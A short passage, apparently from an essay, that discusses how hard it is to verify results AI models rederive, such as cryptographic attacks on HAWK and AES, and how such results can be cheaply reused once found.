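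Someone who looks up an answer can usually also find out whether it is right, but a rederived answer still has to be checked. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* describes checking as the main bottleneck, because models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real. The HAWK attack was easy to check, since the code either recovers a key or doesn't. The attack on AES took a model about a week to find and two researchers nearly a month to confirm. A rederived software exploit needs only a test run, but a rederived procedure in a domain like biology would need laboratory work to confirm it, and each error would waste materials and time.

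Rederiving a result is expensive only the first time, because the model's user can then save it, paste it into later prompts or fine-tune another model on it. The HAWK attack is now described in a published paper that any model with a search tool can read for a few cents.
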